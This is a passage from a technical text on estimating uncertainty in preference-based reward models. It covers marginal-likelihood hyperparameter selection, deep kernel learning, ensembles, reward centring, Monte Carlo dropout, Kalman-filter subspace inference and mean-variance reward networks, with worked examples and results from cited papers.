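The integral rarely has an exact formula, but the Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a normal curve, whose area is known. With D weights, MAP weights ŵ and Hessian H, this gives

log Z ≈ log P(labels | ŵ) + log p(ŵ | τ) + (D/2) log 2π − ½ log det H

For a linear head with a normal prior, the constants cancel and leave

log Z ≈ Σ log σ(mᵢ) − ‖ŵ‖² / (2τ²) − ½ log det(τ²H)

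The sum measures how well the MAP weights fit the labels, and the other two terms penalise flexibility. With a single weight, τ²H is the prior variance divided by the posterior variance, so the last term is larger when the labels rule out more of the prior.

In the earlier case of four annotators who all choose the response with a source, a prior standard deviation of 1 gives a fit of 0.30 and a penalty factor of 0.44. Their product is 0.130, close to the exact marginal likelihood of 0.132.

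A direction in the embedding that no label constrains adds nothing to the penalty, because its posterior is as wide as its prior. A head with 4,096 weights is therefore not automatically worse than one with 20. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a common shortcut, loses this property because it replaces the penalty with ½ D log n, for D weights and n labels, which ignores the prior. For 4,096 weights and 1,000 labels, that penalty is about 14,100, while predicting 0.5 for every pair gives a negative log likelihood of only 693. Under BIC, the head would therefore score worse than this constant prediction whatever the labels were.

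### Predicting each label from the earlier ones

By the chain rule of probability, the same quantity is a sum of log scores:

log Z = Σ log P(label i | labels 1 to i − 1)

The model predicts the first label from the prior alone, the second after learning from the first, and so on. With a prior standard deviation of 1, the four agreeing labels have probabilities of 0.50, 0.59, 0.65 and 0.69, and their product is again 0.132. Reordering the labels can change the individual probabilities but not their product.

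This form shows which labels help estimate the prior variance. Suppose 50 pairs have feature differences that are all perpendicular to one another. Learning one label then changes no other prediction, so every label has probability 0.5 under any prior variance, and Z is always 2⁻⁵⁰. To estimate the prior variance, a developer needs pairs that share features, or labels from several annotators for the same pair.

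The Laplace formula can hide this lack of information because its small error on each label accumulates. For the same 50 labels, with feature differences of length 1, it gives a standard deviation of 1 a marginal likelihood 24 times as high as a standard deviation of 5, although the exact values are equal. Expectation propagation avoids this error because it computes the probability of each unrelated label exactly.

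### The procedure

Benavoli and Azzimonti describe maximising the marginal likelihood as the common way to set a Gaussian process's hyperparameters, with an approximation where no exact formula exists. It works as follows:

1. Choose starting values, fit the reward model, and compute log Z. With few labels, a determinant the size of the number of labels can replace the one over all weights.
2. Compute the slope of log Z with respect to each hyperparameter, usually on a logarithmic scale.
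3. Adjust the hyperparameters uphill, refit, and repeat until log Z stops rising.
4. Restart from several other values and keep the best result. One solution may treat odd answers as noise, while another explains them with a short length-scale.
5. Repeat the process for each kernel or feature set and compare the highest values of log Z. If two models were equally plausible beforehand, a difference of 3 means odds of about 20 to 1.

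For the prior variance of a linear head, the slope has a simple form if the curvature weights in H stay fixed:

∂ log Z / ∂ log τ² = ½ ( ‖ŵ‖² / τ² − γ ),  where γ = D − tr(H⁻¹) / τ²

Here γ is the effective number of weights that the labels determine. Each direction adds between 0, if the labels don't constrain it, and nearly 1, if they determine it closely. Setting the slope to zero gives τ² = ‖ŵ‖² / γ, the squared size of the weights per determined direction. This slope omits a term that arises because the curvature changes with the fit, but automatic differentiation can include it.

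Some choices should stay outside the hyperparameter search. Comparisons can't separate the reward scale from the noise scale, so the developer has to fix one of them. Selecting features with the training labels makes the marginal likelihood too high.

Fitting the prior mean by marginal likelihood carries a similar risk. Lotfi and colleagues fitted a small neural network as the mean of a Gaussian process this way, and the result was overconfident away from the training data. The flexibility penalty doesn't depend on the mean, so it doesn't discourage the network from memorising the data. A developer who centres the prior on an existing reward should therefore fit that reward to data not used to compute the marginal likelihood.

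### Four labels, then five

Even with one weight and one hyperparameter, this method can fail badly on a small dataset. The table shows the exact marginal likelihood for the four agreeing labels, and for those four plus a fifth from an annotator who chooses the response without a source.

| Prior standard deviation | Z, four agree | Probability for the next such pair | Z, four agree and one dissents | Probability for the next such pair |
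|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 | 0.50 | 0.031 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.132 | 0.73 | 0.036 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.226 | 0.86 | 0.032 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.363 | 0.95 | 0.018 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.428 | 0.98 | 0.010 | 0.80 |
| no limit | 0.500 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.80 |

With four agreeing labels, the marginal likelihood keeps rising from 1/16 towards 1/2 as the prior variance grows. Under a very wide prior, almost every weight is large. The positive half of the weights give the four labels a probability near 1 and the negative half give them a probability near 0, so the average is close to 1/2. Maximising Z therefore leads to an infinite prior variance and complete confidence, which the prior was supposed to prevent.

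The flexibility penalty is too small to prevent this. When the standard deviation rises from 1 to 5, the fit in the Laplace formula improves from 0.30 to 0.87, but the penalty factor falls only from 0.44 to 0.39. The Laplace formula has a maximum at a standard deviation of about 12, but only because the approximation is poor for such a skewed posterior. The MAP weight at that setting still gives a probability of 0.99.

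The same problem can arise with many weights. As the prior widens, Z approaches the share of prior reward functions that rank every labelled pair correctly. This share is positive whenever an open region of weights ranks them all correctly, as usually happens with a large embedding. The marginal likelihood may still peak at a finite prior width, but it doesn't have to.

The fifth label moves the best prior standard deviation from infinity to about 1, but the marginal likelihood there is only 15% higher than at zero variance. A normal prior centred on zero gives w and −w equal probability, and the average likelihood of the five labels at those two weights is q(1 − 3q)/2, where q = σ(w)(1 − σ(w)). This average is at most 1/24, at q = 1/6 (w ≈ ±1.32), while the likelihood at zero variance is 1/32. No prior variance can therefore improve on zero variance by more than a factor of 4/3.

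Five labels barely help to choose among standard deviations from 0 to 2, since the marginal likelihood varies by only about 15% over that range. The choice affects predictions much more, changing the probability for the next such pair from 0.50 to 0.74.

Hundreds of labels can be enough to tell whether margins have a standard deviation of 1 or 2, if two people label each pair. Over many unrelated pairs, the two people agree on 59% if the standard deviation is 1 and on 70% if it is 2. If the true value is 2, it takes about 115 pairs, or 230 labels, to reach average odds of 20 to 1 in favor of 2 over 1.

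### More length-scales than labels

Fitting a separate length-scale for each feature should reveal which features matter, because a feature with a long length-scale has little effect on the predicted reward. It also takes far more information than fitting one shared length-scale. In their 2018 study of convincing arguments, Simpson and Gurevych used 32,310 features but had only 11,642 cleaned labels.

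They compared this with the median rule, which bases each feature's length-scale on the median difference in that feature and uses no preference labels. The formula in the 2018 paper divides the median by the number of features, which would make almost every similarity zero, so the intended operation is probably multiplication.

| Setting the length-scales | Accuracy | Cross-entropy | Time for each held-out debate |
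|---|---|---|---|
| Median rule | 0.79 | 0.47 | about 10 minutes |
| Maximising the marginal likelihood | 0.80 | 0.51 | about 2 hours |

Optimisation improved accuracy by a point but made the probabilities worse, which is consistent with the model having greater confidence in its mistakes. A developer who wanted calibrated probabilities would have done better to set the hyperparameters with the rule, which took a twelfth as long as optimisation.

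Simpson and Gurevych stopped the optimiser after 25 steps, and it reached that limit in every timed run, so the test doesn't show what full optimisation would have achieved. Most length-scales had hardly changed. In the debates where optimisation raised accuracy by more than three points, only 33 of the 32,010 linguistic features had an average length-scale below 99% of the starting value. The largest reductions were for positive sentiment and the proportion of long words. Using one length-scale for each group of features, such as sentiment or grammar, would leave far fewer values to estimate.

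### Whether it measures the right thing

Lotfi and colleagues object to the marginal likelihood itself as a criterion, because it measures how well the prior predicted the training labels, and a developer wants to know how well the posterior will predict new ones. A model with a vague prior may predict the first few labels badly and then learn quickly. Those early predictions lower its marginal likelihood even if the final model predicts new labels very well.

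One example compares two models built from sums of sines and cosines, one with nine frequencies and one with three, on data from a curve with nine frequencies. With 100 data points, the nine-frequency model fits the true curve much better, but its log marginal likelihood is lower (28.9, compared with 53.8). It predicts new points better with about 50 or more training points, yet its marginal likelihood stays lower until there are 297. A better prior, which favors small weights for high frequencies, gives good predictions at every dataset size.

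A related bias can appear when fitting a Gaussian process's length-scale by maximising the marginal likelihood. Across 100 simulated datasets with a true length-scale of 4, the fitted values were too long on average, especially for datasets with fewer than 20 points. A reward model with too long a length-scale would smooth over real differences between similar responses.

Lotfi and colleagues propose a partial remedy, the conditional marginal likelihood, which drops the first terms of the sum. The developer fits the posterior to some of the labels and scores how well it predicts the rest. They expect the greatest benefit on small datasets, where the early terms make up more of the total. They acknowledge that the method can still overfit, because it also selects a single best setting.

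Four unanimous labels show that limitation. If the model learns from two of them and predicts the other two, the conditional marginal likelihood rises from 1/4 at zero variance towards 1 as the variance grows, so the optimal variance is still infinite.

Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, prove that the log marginal likelihood, log Z, is exactly a sum of cross-validation scores, one for each number p of held-out labels from 1 to n. Each score is the average log score for predicting a held-out label from the remaining n − p labels, taken over every possible choice of p held-out labels. Leave-one-out cross-validation uses only the p = 1 term. The marginal likelihood also includes predictions made from almost no data and, at p = n, from none. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) remarks that validation sets as large as the whole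 dataset seem a bit odd.

Fong and Holmes use 100 points from a straight line to show that the prior can change which model has the highest marginal likelihood. When the slope had a prior variance of 0.1 or 1, the straight-line model scored highest. When the variance was 10,000, a constant model scored highest on the same data. One variant of their alternative to the marginal likelihood starts scoring after 10% of the data, and it selected the straight line under all three priors.

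Preference labels reduce this problem. With continuous data, a vague prior can give the first observation a probability density near zero, whereas a zero-mean reward model gives the first preference label a probability of 0.5 under any prior variance.

*Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (Lyle, 2022) connects a model's training speed with its marginal likelihood. Lotfi and colleagues reply that a faster learner can have a lower marginal likelihood if it starts from worse predictions. This objection has less force for zero-mean reward models because they all start from the same prediction, though their later predictions can still differ for reasons that don't affect the final model.

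Kirsch (2023), in *Bayesian Model Selection*, argues that the conditional marginal likelihood does not solve the small-data problem. He distinguishes a prior that conflicts with the data, whose effect fades as data accumulate, from a model that cannot represent the truth, whose error remains. A model with a good prior and the wrong form can predict better at first but worse later. The conditional marginal likelihood sums scores over part of this learning period, which Kirsch warns can be long, so it can still select the model that will predict worse.

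These objections matter most when comparing very different models. They matter less when a developer tunes one prior variance for a reward head on fixed features, because the marginal likelihood at least shows when margins are far too large or too small for the observed agreement.

### When the kernel is a trained network

Deep kernel learning passes each input through a neural network and applies a standard kernel to the output. It treats the network's weights as hyperparameters and fits them all by maximising the marginal likelihood. This method could train a reward model's embedding and Gaussian process together, and in theory the marginal likelihood's penalty on flexibility would prevent overfitting.

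Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, found that maximizing the marginal likelihood often did not prevent overfitting. On a regression problem with one input and 200 points, the deep kernel model's fitted curve was jagged and was far off outside the range of the data. An ordinary network with the same layers overfitted less.

They explain this by splitting the log marginal likelihood into a data-fit term and a complexity term. In regression with N points, if the model can adjust the overall variance of the function, the data-fit term equals −N/2 at the optimum for any kernel. Kernels then differ only in the complexity term, which a network can reduce by making all the inputs highly correlated. A kernel with few hyperparameters has little room to do this.

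Their results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, show the effect on calibration. Both Gaussian process versions below start from the same trained network. Training uses batches of 500 images and maximizes a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood.

| Model | Objective per image | Test accuracy | Test log score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network frozen, Gaussian process fitted | −0.02 | 79% | −1.07 | 13% |
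| Network and Gaussian process fitted together | 0.00 | 79% | −1.45 | 15% |
| Ordinary network | not applicable | 79% | −2.88 | 19% |

Tuning the network improved the objective but worsened the test log score and calibration. With smaller batches of 100 images, the jointly fitted version did about as well as the frozen one. Ober and colleagues attribute this to random variation between batches, which discourages overfitting. Both versions were still better calibrated than the ordinary network.

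Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), who developed deep kernel learning, dispute the explanation in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*. They point out that the best overall variance depends on the kernel's other settings, so substituting it into the formula puts a data-fit term back into what Ober and colleagues call complexity. They also argue that if reducing complexity dominated, ordinary RBF kernels would always end up with huge length-scales and nearly straight fits, which doesn't happen.

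Their algebra weakens the claim that data fit stops mattering, but it doesn't change the test results. Wilson and colleagues accept that the marginal likelihood can be a poor guide to performance on new data. Their suggestions include training the network and then freezing it. *Meta-learning Adaptive Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes for Molecular Property Prediction* (2022) supports Ober and colleagues, arguing that a deep kernel can overfit a small dataset while appearing simple.

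Preference labels allow an even simpler form of overfitting. A network can map every chosen response to 1 and every rejected response to 0. All the labels then agree about one feature, as in the four-label example. With a wide enough prior, the marginal likelihood approaches 1/2 for any number of labels, even random ones. For 1,000 random labels, it should be 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. A developer with few preference labels should therefore freeze the embedding and use the marginal likelihood only to choose a few kernel settings.

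Laplace-LoRA is less prone to this problem because Yang and colleagues trained the adapter weights first and used the marginal likelihood only to set the prior variance. But its calibration on the medium Winogrande dataset was better when they used held-out questions to choose the prior variance and stopping point. The Laplace formula may also be unreliable for language models. *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* shows that the formula's assumptions fit poorly with random training batches and normalisation layers, both of which are standard in these models.

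### Alternatives with few labels

Cross-validation estimates the log score on labels the model has not seen, which is what the developer wants to know, but the estimate is noisy when the dataset is small. Suppose people choose the first response 70% of the time, and two settings give that choice probabilities of 0.7 and 0.8. On 50 held-out labels, the overconfident setting will get the better log score 22% of the time. Cross-validation also needs a separate fit for each setting and each held-out group, so it can't be used to set thousands of length-scales.

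Leave-one-out cross-validation doesn't solve the problem of unanimous labels either. When one of the four labels is held out, the other three still agree with it, so the held-out score keeps improving as the prior widens. Once the fifth, dissenting label is added, cross-validation selects a prior standard deviation just below 1, close to the value that maximizes the marginal likelihood.

Leave-one-out can fail to favour a simpler, true model strongly enough, as it did in experiments discussed in *Comments on Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*. This known weakness matters when the aim is to find the true model, but keeping an unnecessary feature in a reward model does little harm if its weight is small.

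A hyperprior is a prior on the hyperparameter. Multiplying Z by it before maximising can rule out infinite variance. In the four-label example, Z is at most eight times its value at zero variance, so even a mild hyperprior that declines towards zero at large variances will make the chosen variance finite. Simpson and Gurevych put a gamma distribution on the inverse of the reward variance and updated it together with the rewards. They chose the gamma distribution's settings by comparing three candidates on the training data, so their method still needed some tuning.

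Averaging over the hyperparameter avoids choosing a single value. The developer fits the model under several prior standard deviations and averages the predictions, weighting each fit by its marginal likelihood times the hyperprior probability of its standard deviation. The next table compares the approaches on the same labels. The average in the table uses prior standard deviations of 1, 2 and 5, with equal hyperprior probabilities.

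| How to set the prior standard deviation | Next such pair after four agreeing labels | After a fifth label that dissents |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the marginal likelihood | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Leave-one-out cross-validation | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Average over 1, 2 and 5 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Fix it at 2 in advance | 0.86 | 0.74 |

One extra label changes the first two predictions by about a third but changes the average much less. The average still depends on the candidate values, since adding 50 to the list would give higher probabilities after unanimous labels. For a linear head, fitting all three candidates takes seconds.

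Averaging takes much more computation when the hyperparameters include a whole network. Ober and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a gradient-based sampling method, on their 200-point problem, and the overfitting disappeared. That method was too slow for their image datasets. On CIFAR-10, a faster sampler gave an ECE of 13%, compared with 15% for the jointly fitted model trained with batches of 100, but its accuracy was about one point lower.

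The remaining option is to take the settings from related tasks. If earlier users have each labelled a few pairs, a developer can choose the single prior variance that maximizes the sum of their log marginal likelihoods. If one user gives four answers one way and one the other, a prior standard deviation of 1 is only 1.12 times as likely as 2. If 100 users each gave such answers, the combined odds would be nearly 90,000 to 1 in favor of 1. The new user's few labels are then needed only to estimate that person's weights.

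Borrowing a prior variance from earlier tasks works only if the new task resembles them. A variance learned from easy comparisons, where people nearly always agree, will make the model overconfident when two responses are similar in quality. If the new task uses a different embedding, developers should transfer the standard deviation of the margin and recompute the variance of the weights from it.

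## Estimating uncertainty when the whole network is trained

A posterior over a reward head measures uncertainty only in the head's weights. When developers train the inner layers as well, the embedding also depends on the labels, and the number of uncertain weights rises from thousands to millions or billions. Laplace-LoRA approximates the curvature for a small set of added weights. Instead of using curvature, the other common methods train several networks, perturb one network at random, track a few hundred directions among the weights, or have the network output its own uncertainty estimate. *RewardUQ* compared several of these methods and found that none was consistently best.

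### Ensembles

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained separately for the same task, and the spread of their predictions estimates their uncertainty. To build each member, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) copies a pretrained language model, replaces its final layer with a randomly initialised one, and fine-tunes the entire network on human comparisons. For each member, the paper also randomly assigns every label a weight of 0 or 2 that stays fixed throughout training, so the member learns from about half the labels, each counted twice. This imitates the bootstrap, which refits a model to random resamples of the data.

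In the earlier example of four agreeing labels, the exact posterior variance of the weight is 0.59 when the prior variance is 1. For comparison, the table gives the variance across a very large ensemble whose members all use the same prior strength.

| How the members differ | Variance of the weight |
|---|---|
| Starting point of the optimiser only | 0 |
| Random label weights of 0 or 2 | 0.12 |
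| Each is pulled towards its own random draw from the prior, instead of towards 0 | 0.34 |
| Random label weights and random draws from the prior | 0.53 |
| Exact posterior | 0.59 |

Starting ensemble members from different points adds no variance here because the loss has a single minimum, which every member reaches. A deep network's loss has many minima, so its members end up in different places, but the size of that spread need not depend on the number of labels. Resampling the data adds little variance when the labels agree. Most of the missing variance comes from the prior, and pulling each member towards its own random draw from the prior restores it. *RewardUQ* does this with a penalty that keeps each member's weights near their random starting values. The penalty reproduces a chosen prior only if the starting values have that prior's variance and the penalty has the matching strength.

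Most ensembles have five members, which is too few to measure a spread well. If the members' margins are normally distributed, the standard deviation computed from five of them falls, in 90% of cases, between 0.42 and 1.54 times the true value. With 100 members, the range is 0.88 to 1.12.

Developers should also average the members' probabilities instead of their margins. Suppose three members give a margin of 6 and two give a margin of 0. The average margin is 3.6, which corresponds to a probability of 0.97, but the average probability is 0.80.

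The compute and memory an ensemble needs depend on how much of the network its members share. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) describes three versions, in which each member has its own full model, its own LoRA adapter or its own final layer.

| Five members with separate | Training | Prediction for one response |
|---|---|---|
| Full models | five full fine-tuning runs | five passes, with five networks in memory |
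| LoRA adapters | five adapter runs on one shared network | five passes, with one network in memory |
| Heads on a frozen network | one pass to store the embeddings, then five small fits | one pass |

Five rank-8 adapters for Llama2-7B have about 30 million weights in total, compared with 35 billion for five full models. The repeated passes still take a lot of compute. *RewardUQ* tested ensembles of heads on models with up to 32 billion parameters, but tested LoRA ensembles only on models with up to 4 billion.

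Averaging improves predictions a little. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* reports that, compared with a single model, averaging five reward models raised accuracy from 82.9% to 84.8% and lowered log loss from 0.492 to 0.466 on RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models.

Ensembles typically fail because all the members make the same mistake, so the spread is small where the reward is wrong. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much of this comes from shared pretraining. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each copy five times. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when one reward model picked the best of several responses, reward models from the same pretrained copy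 rated its choices higher than those from other copies did. Members that differ only in fine-tuning therefore share errors that models from a different pretraining run would reveal.

Few developers can afford to pretrain five language models, and even doing so doesn't remove errors that come from the labels. Eisenstein and colleagues found that all the members of an ensemble could overrate a wordy reply that didn't answer the question. Members that share most of their weights may be too similar unless training pushes them apart. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) adds a training term that does this for the adapters. The term left accuracy at 69.7% in one comparison and raised it from 71% to 72% in another. Ensemble spread has also been a poor guide to which pairs people should label.

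### Why the rewards must be centred

Each ensemble member can learn a different value for the arbitrary constant in a prompt's scores. Suppose three reward models score two responses to the same prompt.

| Reward model | Response 1 | Response 2 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | −5 | −3 | −2 |

The scores for response 1 have a standard deviation of 6.0, but the margins have a standard deviation of only 2.1. A cautious developer might rank responses by their lowest score in the ensemble. Model C has the lowest constant, so both minimums come from it, and response 2 ranks higher even though the other two models favour response 1. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that medians and minimums are meaningless unless the constants agree.

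Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) measured the effect in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, using ten reward models trained on the same data with the same settings. The models' scores range from 1 to 20.

| RewardBench category | Average variance of the chosen response's score | Average variance of the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Hard chat | 4.95 | 0.80 |
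| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

Chat has the most variable margins, even though its raw scores suggest the least uncertainty. For reasoning, nearly all the variation in scores is common to both responses. If the two scores had independent errors of equal size, the margin's variance would be about 9.4, a hundred times the measured value. The small variance doesn't mean the models judge reasoning well, since they could all be making the same mistakes or giving both responses nearly the same score.

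Eisenstein and colleagues centre the rewards during training by adding a small penalty to the loss for each pair:

η × (r(chosen) + r(rejected))²

The penalty is smallest when the two scores add up to zero, so a margin of 2 becomes scores of 1 and −1. The penalty doesn't affect the margin, because adding the same constant to both scores changes their sum but not their difference. After centring, the errors in the two scores are equal and opposite, so the standard deviation of the margin is exactly the sum of the two scores' standard deviations. *RewardUQ* uses this sum to compute its bounds.

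Training can make the ensemble members' constants agree only on the labelled pairs, so the constants may still differ on new prompts. Measuring the spread of the members' margins between two responses avoids this problem without retraining. To compare many responses to one prompt, a developer can subtract each member's average score over those responses from each of its scores.

### Dropout at prediction time

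Dropout sets a random share of a network's weights or internal values to zero at each training step, which discourages overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout continues this at prediction time. The developer runs the same pair through the network many times, each time with a different random choice of what to zero, called a mask, and uses the spread of the margins as the uncertainty. Both responses need the same mask in each run so that the error they share cancels.

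Estimating uncertainty with dropout requires training only one network. Prediction takes one full pass for each dropout mask, unless dropout applies only near the output. *RewardUQ* applies it just before the final layer of a language model trained by direct preference optimization (DPO), so the earlier layers, which account for most of the computation, run only once per response. DPO needs no separate reward model. The reward is proportional to the log of the ratio between the response's probability under the trained model and its probability under the original model.

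The weakness is that the spread depends on the dropout rate more than on the evidence. Take a linear head that drops each entry of the embedding with probability p and divides the remaining entries by 1 − p. For weights w and feature differences d, the variance of the margin is

p / (1 − p) × Σ wⱼ² dⱼ²

The formula for the variance from dropout doesn't include the number of labels. If the weights start at zero, this variance is zero before any training, although nothing is known yet. Suppose 400 people compare a response that cites a source with one that doesn't, and 70% choose the one that does. The fitted weight is about 0.85, and a dropout rate of 30% gives a variance of 0.31, while the posterior variance under a prior variance of 1 is 0.012. Dropout in deeper layers has no such simple formula, but the developer still has to choose the rate.

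Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, tested dropout at this rate on simulated robots. In runs with 5 to 150 masks, dropout's average log score on new pairs was between −0.82 and −0.61, compared with −0.69 for predicting 0.5 every time.

### Filtering in a small subspace

Zhou and Biyik's method, PreferenceEKF, keeps a normal posterior over a few hundred combinations of weights. After every label, it updates the posterior with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements. Here the network weights are the unknown position, and each preference label is a measurement.

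Their reward model is a small network with two hidden layers of 64 units, which scores short segments of robot movement. The connections between the hidden layers alone number 4,096. The method works as follows:

1. Train the full network on eight labelled pairs for 420 steps of gradient descent. Discard the first 20 sets of weights and keep every second one after that, which leaves 200.
2. Use a singular value decomposition to find the 200 main directions in which these weights varied, and store them as the columns of a matrix A. The full weights are then θ = θ* + Az, where θ* is the final set of trained weights and z has 200 entries.
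3. Give z a normal prior with mean 0 and a variance of 0.07 in every direction.
4. After each new label, update the mean μ and covariance Σ of z.
5. To make a prediction, draw 100 values of z, convert each to a full network, and average the predicted probabilities.

For the update, let p be the predicted probability that the annotator picks segment a over segment b, and let y be 1 if the annotator does so and 0 otherwise. Write g for the gradient of a segment's reward with respect to the full weights. For a single predicted probability, the filter computes

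h = p(1 − p) Aᵀ(g_a − g_b)

S = hᵀΣh + V

K = Σh / S

and then replaces μ with μ + K(y − p) and Σ with Σ − S KKᵀ. The vector h describes how the predicted probability responds to each direction in z. The gain, K, moves the mean further in directions where the posterior is still wide. Before each update, the filter also adds 0.0001 to every variance so that it can keep learning.

The filter treats a yes-or-no label as a continuous measurement with noise variance V, which Zhou and Biyik fix at 0.07. The variance of a label is actually p(1 − p), or 0.25 for an evenly matched pair, so the filter updates too far on such pairs. Suppose a model has one feature, whose weight has prior variance 1, and an annotator picks the response with that feature. The exact probability that the next annotator will do the same is 0.59. After one update, the filter gives 0.70 with V at 0.07 and 0.59 with V at 0.25.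 Zhou and Biyik report that performance is sensitive to all the noise settings. A small V and a wide prior together made the test score rise over the first few labels and then fall steadily.

The choice of subspace can also cause overconfidence, because the posterior has no variance in any direction that A leaves out. In a linear model, gradient descent on eight labels can move the weights in at most eight directions. A network's gradients change during training, which adds some directions, but all of them still come from the same eight labels. Random directions did at least as well as the fitted ones once the subspace was large enough, and they require no initial labels.

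The main test covered 12 control tasks and used 12 random seeds. Each task had 60 labelled pairs in addition to the initial eight. A program generated the labels from each task's true reward, and 5–15% of them were wrong. Zhou and Biyik scored each method by its average log-likelihood on 3,000 new pairs over the course of labelling.

| Method compared with PreferenceEKF | PreferenceEKF's average lead | Runtime |
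|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.05 | roughly five times as long |
| Dropout | 0.25 | longer |
| Laplace approximation over the whole network | 0.21 | 355 minutes |
| Sampling the posterior of the last layer | 0.01 | 780 minutes |

PreferenceEKF took 12 minutes. Its lead over last-layer sampling was not statistically significant. The Laplace approximation used a fixed prior variance of 0.001, so a better setting might have narrowed the gap.

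The speed-up depends on labels arriving one at a time. PreferenceEKF processes only the newest label, while the other methods refit to all the labels whenever a new one arrives. If a developer collects 60 labels before training, an ensemble needs only one round of fitting, and most of the speed-up disappears.

The main calibration results come from one task and three seeds. PreferenceEKF had the lowest ECE, and it came second to an ensemble on Brier score (the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome). Reliability diagrams pooled over all 12 tasks also favoured PreferenceEKF and last-layer sampling. However, the test data always list the preferred segment second. If the ECE calculation groups pairs by the predicted probability of the second segment, the observed frequency is 1 in every group, and ECE rewards confidence instead of calibration. The diagrams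 cover only half of the probability range, which suggests that Zhou and Biyik correctly grouped pairs by the probability of whichever segment the model rated more likely to be preferred.

No method predicted well on labels from real crowd workers. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the workers had different preferences, which a single normal posterior can't represent. Results were better on recordings of real robot arms, but those labels were based on whether each attempt succeeded, not on people's judgments.

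Nobody has shown that the method works for a large language model, and Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether it would. For a network with 7 billion weights, A would have 1.4 trillion entries. Restricting the subspace to 6 million LoRA weights would reduce that to 1.2 billion, which fits on one graphics card, but scoring each response with 100 sampled adapters would still take 100 passes. For image inputs, Zhou and Biyik froze the image network after initial training and filtered only the head's weights. A linear head on a language model would not need a subspace, because it could keep its full covariance.

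### Networks that output a mean and a variance

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, or PURM, adds a second output to an ordinary reward model. For each response, the network produces a mean reward μ and the logarithm of a standard deviation s. The probability of preferring A to B is the average of σ(z), where z is normal with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance s_A² + s_B². Training estimates this average from random draws and adjusts both outputs to make the observed labels more likely. PURM uses almost the same compute as an ordinary reward model, since it trains one network and runs it once per response. On RewardBench, PURM reached 84.2% accuracy, slightly below the 84.8% from averaging five models.

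It's tempting to read s as epistemic uncertainty, but the training objective doesn't support that. If 70% of people choose response A, the model fits the labels equally well with any of these combinations:

| Mean margin | Variance of the margin | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 1.36 | 4 | 0.70 |
| 2.29 | 16 | 0.70 |

With a million more labels on this pair, epistemic uncertainty would shrink towards zero, but all three combinations would remain equally good. When the mean margin is 0, every variance gives a probability of 0.5. The model could therefore assign any variance to the formal and casual responses that divide people evenly, and to the two unlabelled answers about Icelandic law.

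Small datasets make the problem worse. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* explains that training lowers the variance when the model ranks a labelled pair correctly and raises it when the model ranks the pair wrongly. A large network can rank every pair in a small dataset correctly, so training lowers the variance on all of them, even though epistemic uncertainty should be high with so little data.

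In one of the paper's experiments, PURM's uncertainty responded to label noise. It rose as the share of deliberately reversed training labels increased towards one half, and fell again beyond that. Ensembles didn't show this pattern.

In a second experiment, PURM's uncertainty was higher for mathematics, law, Chinese and Japanese than for ordinary chat. This may be further evidence of epistemic uncertainty, but the paper measures uncertainty by how much each response's reward distribution overlaps with those of other responses, which depends on the means as well as on s. Two distributions with a standard deviation of 1 have an overlap of 0.14 if their means are 4 apart and 1 if their means are equal. A set of similar mathematics answers could therefore look uncertain only because they all receive similar scores. The ensemble's uncertainty in this comparison was the spread of its raw scores,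 which the arbitrary constants can dominate.

### Anchor labels for the variance

Fang and colleagues fix the scale that comparisons leave undetermined with two anchor labels per response, one for a low quality threshold t₁ and one for a high threshold t₂. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of passing them, and z₁ and z₂ are the corresponding normal quantiles, then

s = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂)  and  r = t₁ + s z₁

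Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84% of people think a response passes the low threshold and 31% think it passes the high one, the quantiles are 1.0 and −0.5, so s is 1.33 and r is 0.33. If the shares are instead 99.6% and 9%, r is still 0.33 but s is 0.5. The two responses have the same average quality, but people disagree more about the first.

Each response in the training data has only one pair of anchor labels, so the network has to estimate these percentages from similar responses. Training minimises the preference loss plus a weighted loss for the anchor labels.

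Fang and colleagues tested the method on datasets in which several annotators, human or AI, judged each pair. The table compares models built on Llama-3.2-3B, with anchor labels from the AI judge DeepSeek-V4-Flash. PPE-P is another test set for reward models.

| Training data | Anchor labels | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench log loss | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
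| MultiPref, 8,000 pairs | no | 73.2% | 0.584 | 57.7% | 0.680 |
| MultiPref, 8,000 pairs | yes | 80.4% | 0.502 | 58.2% | 0.672 |
| HelpSteer3, 20,000 pairs | no | 78.7% | 0.644 | 60.3% | 0.932 |
| HelpSteer3, 20,000 pairs | yes | 83.8% | 0.457 | 61.4% | 0.742 |

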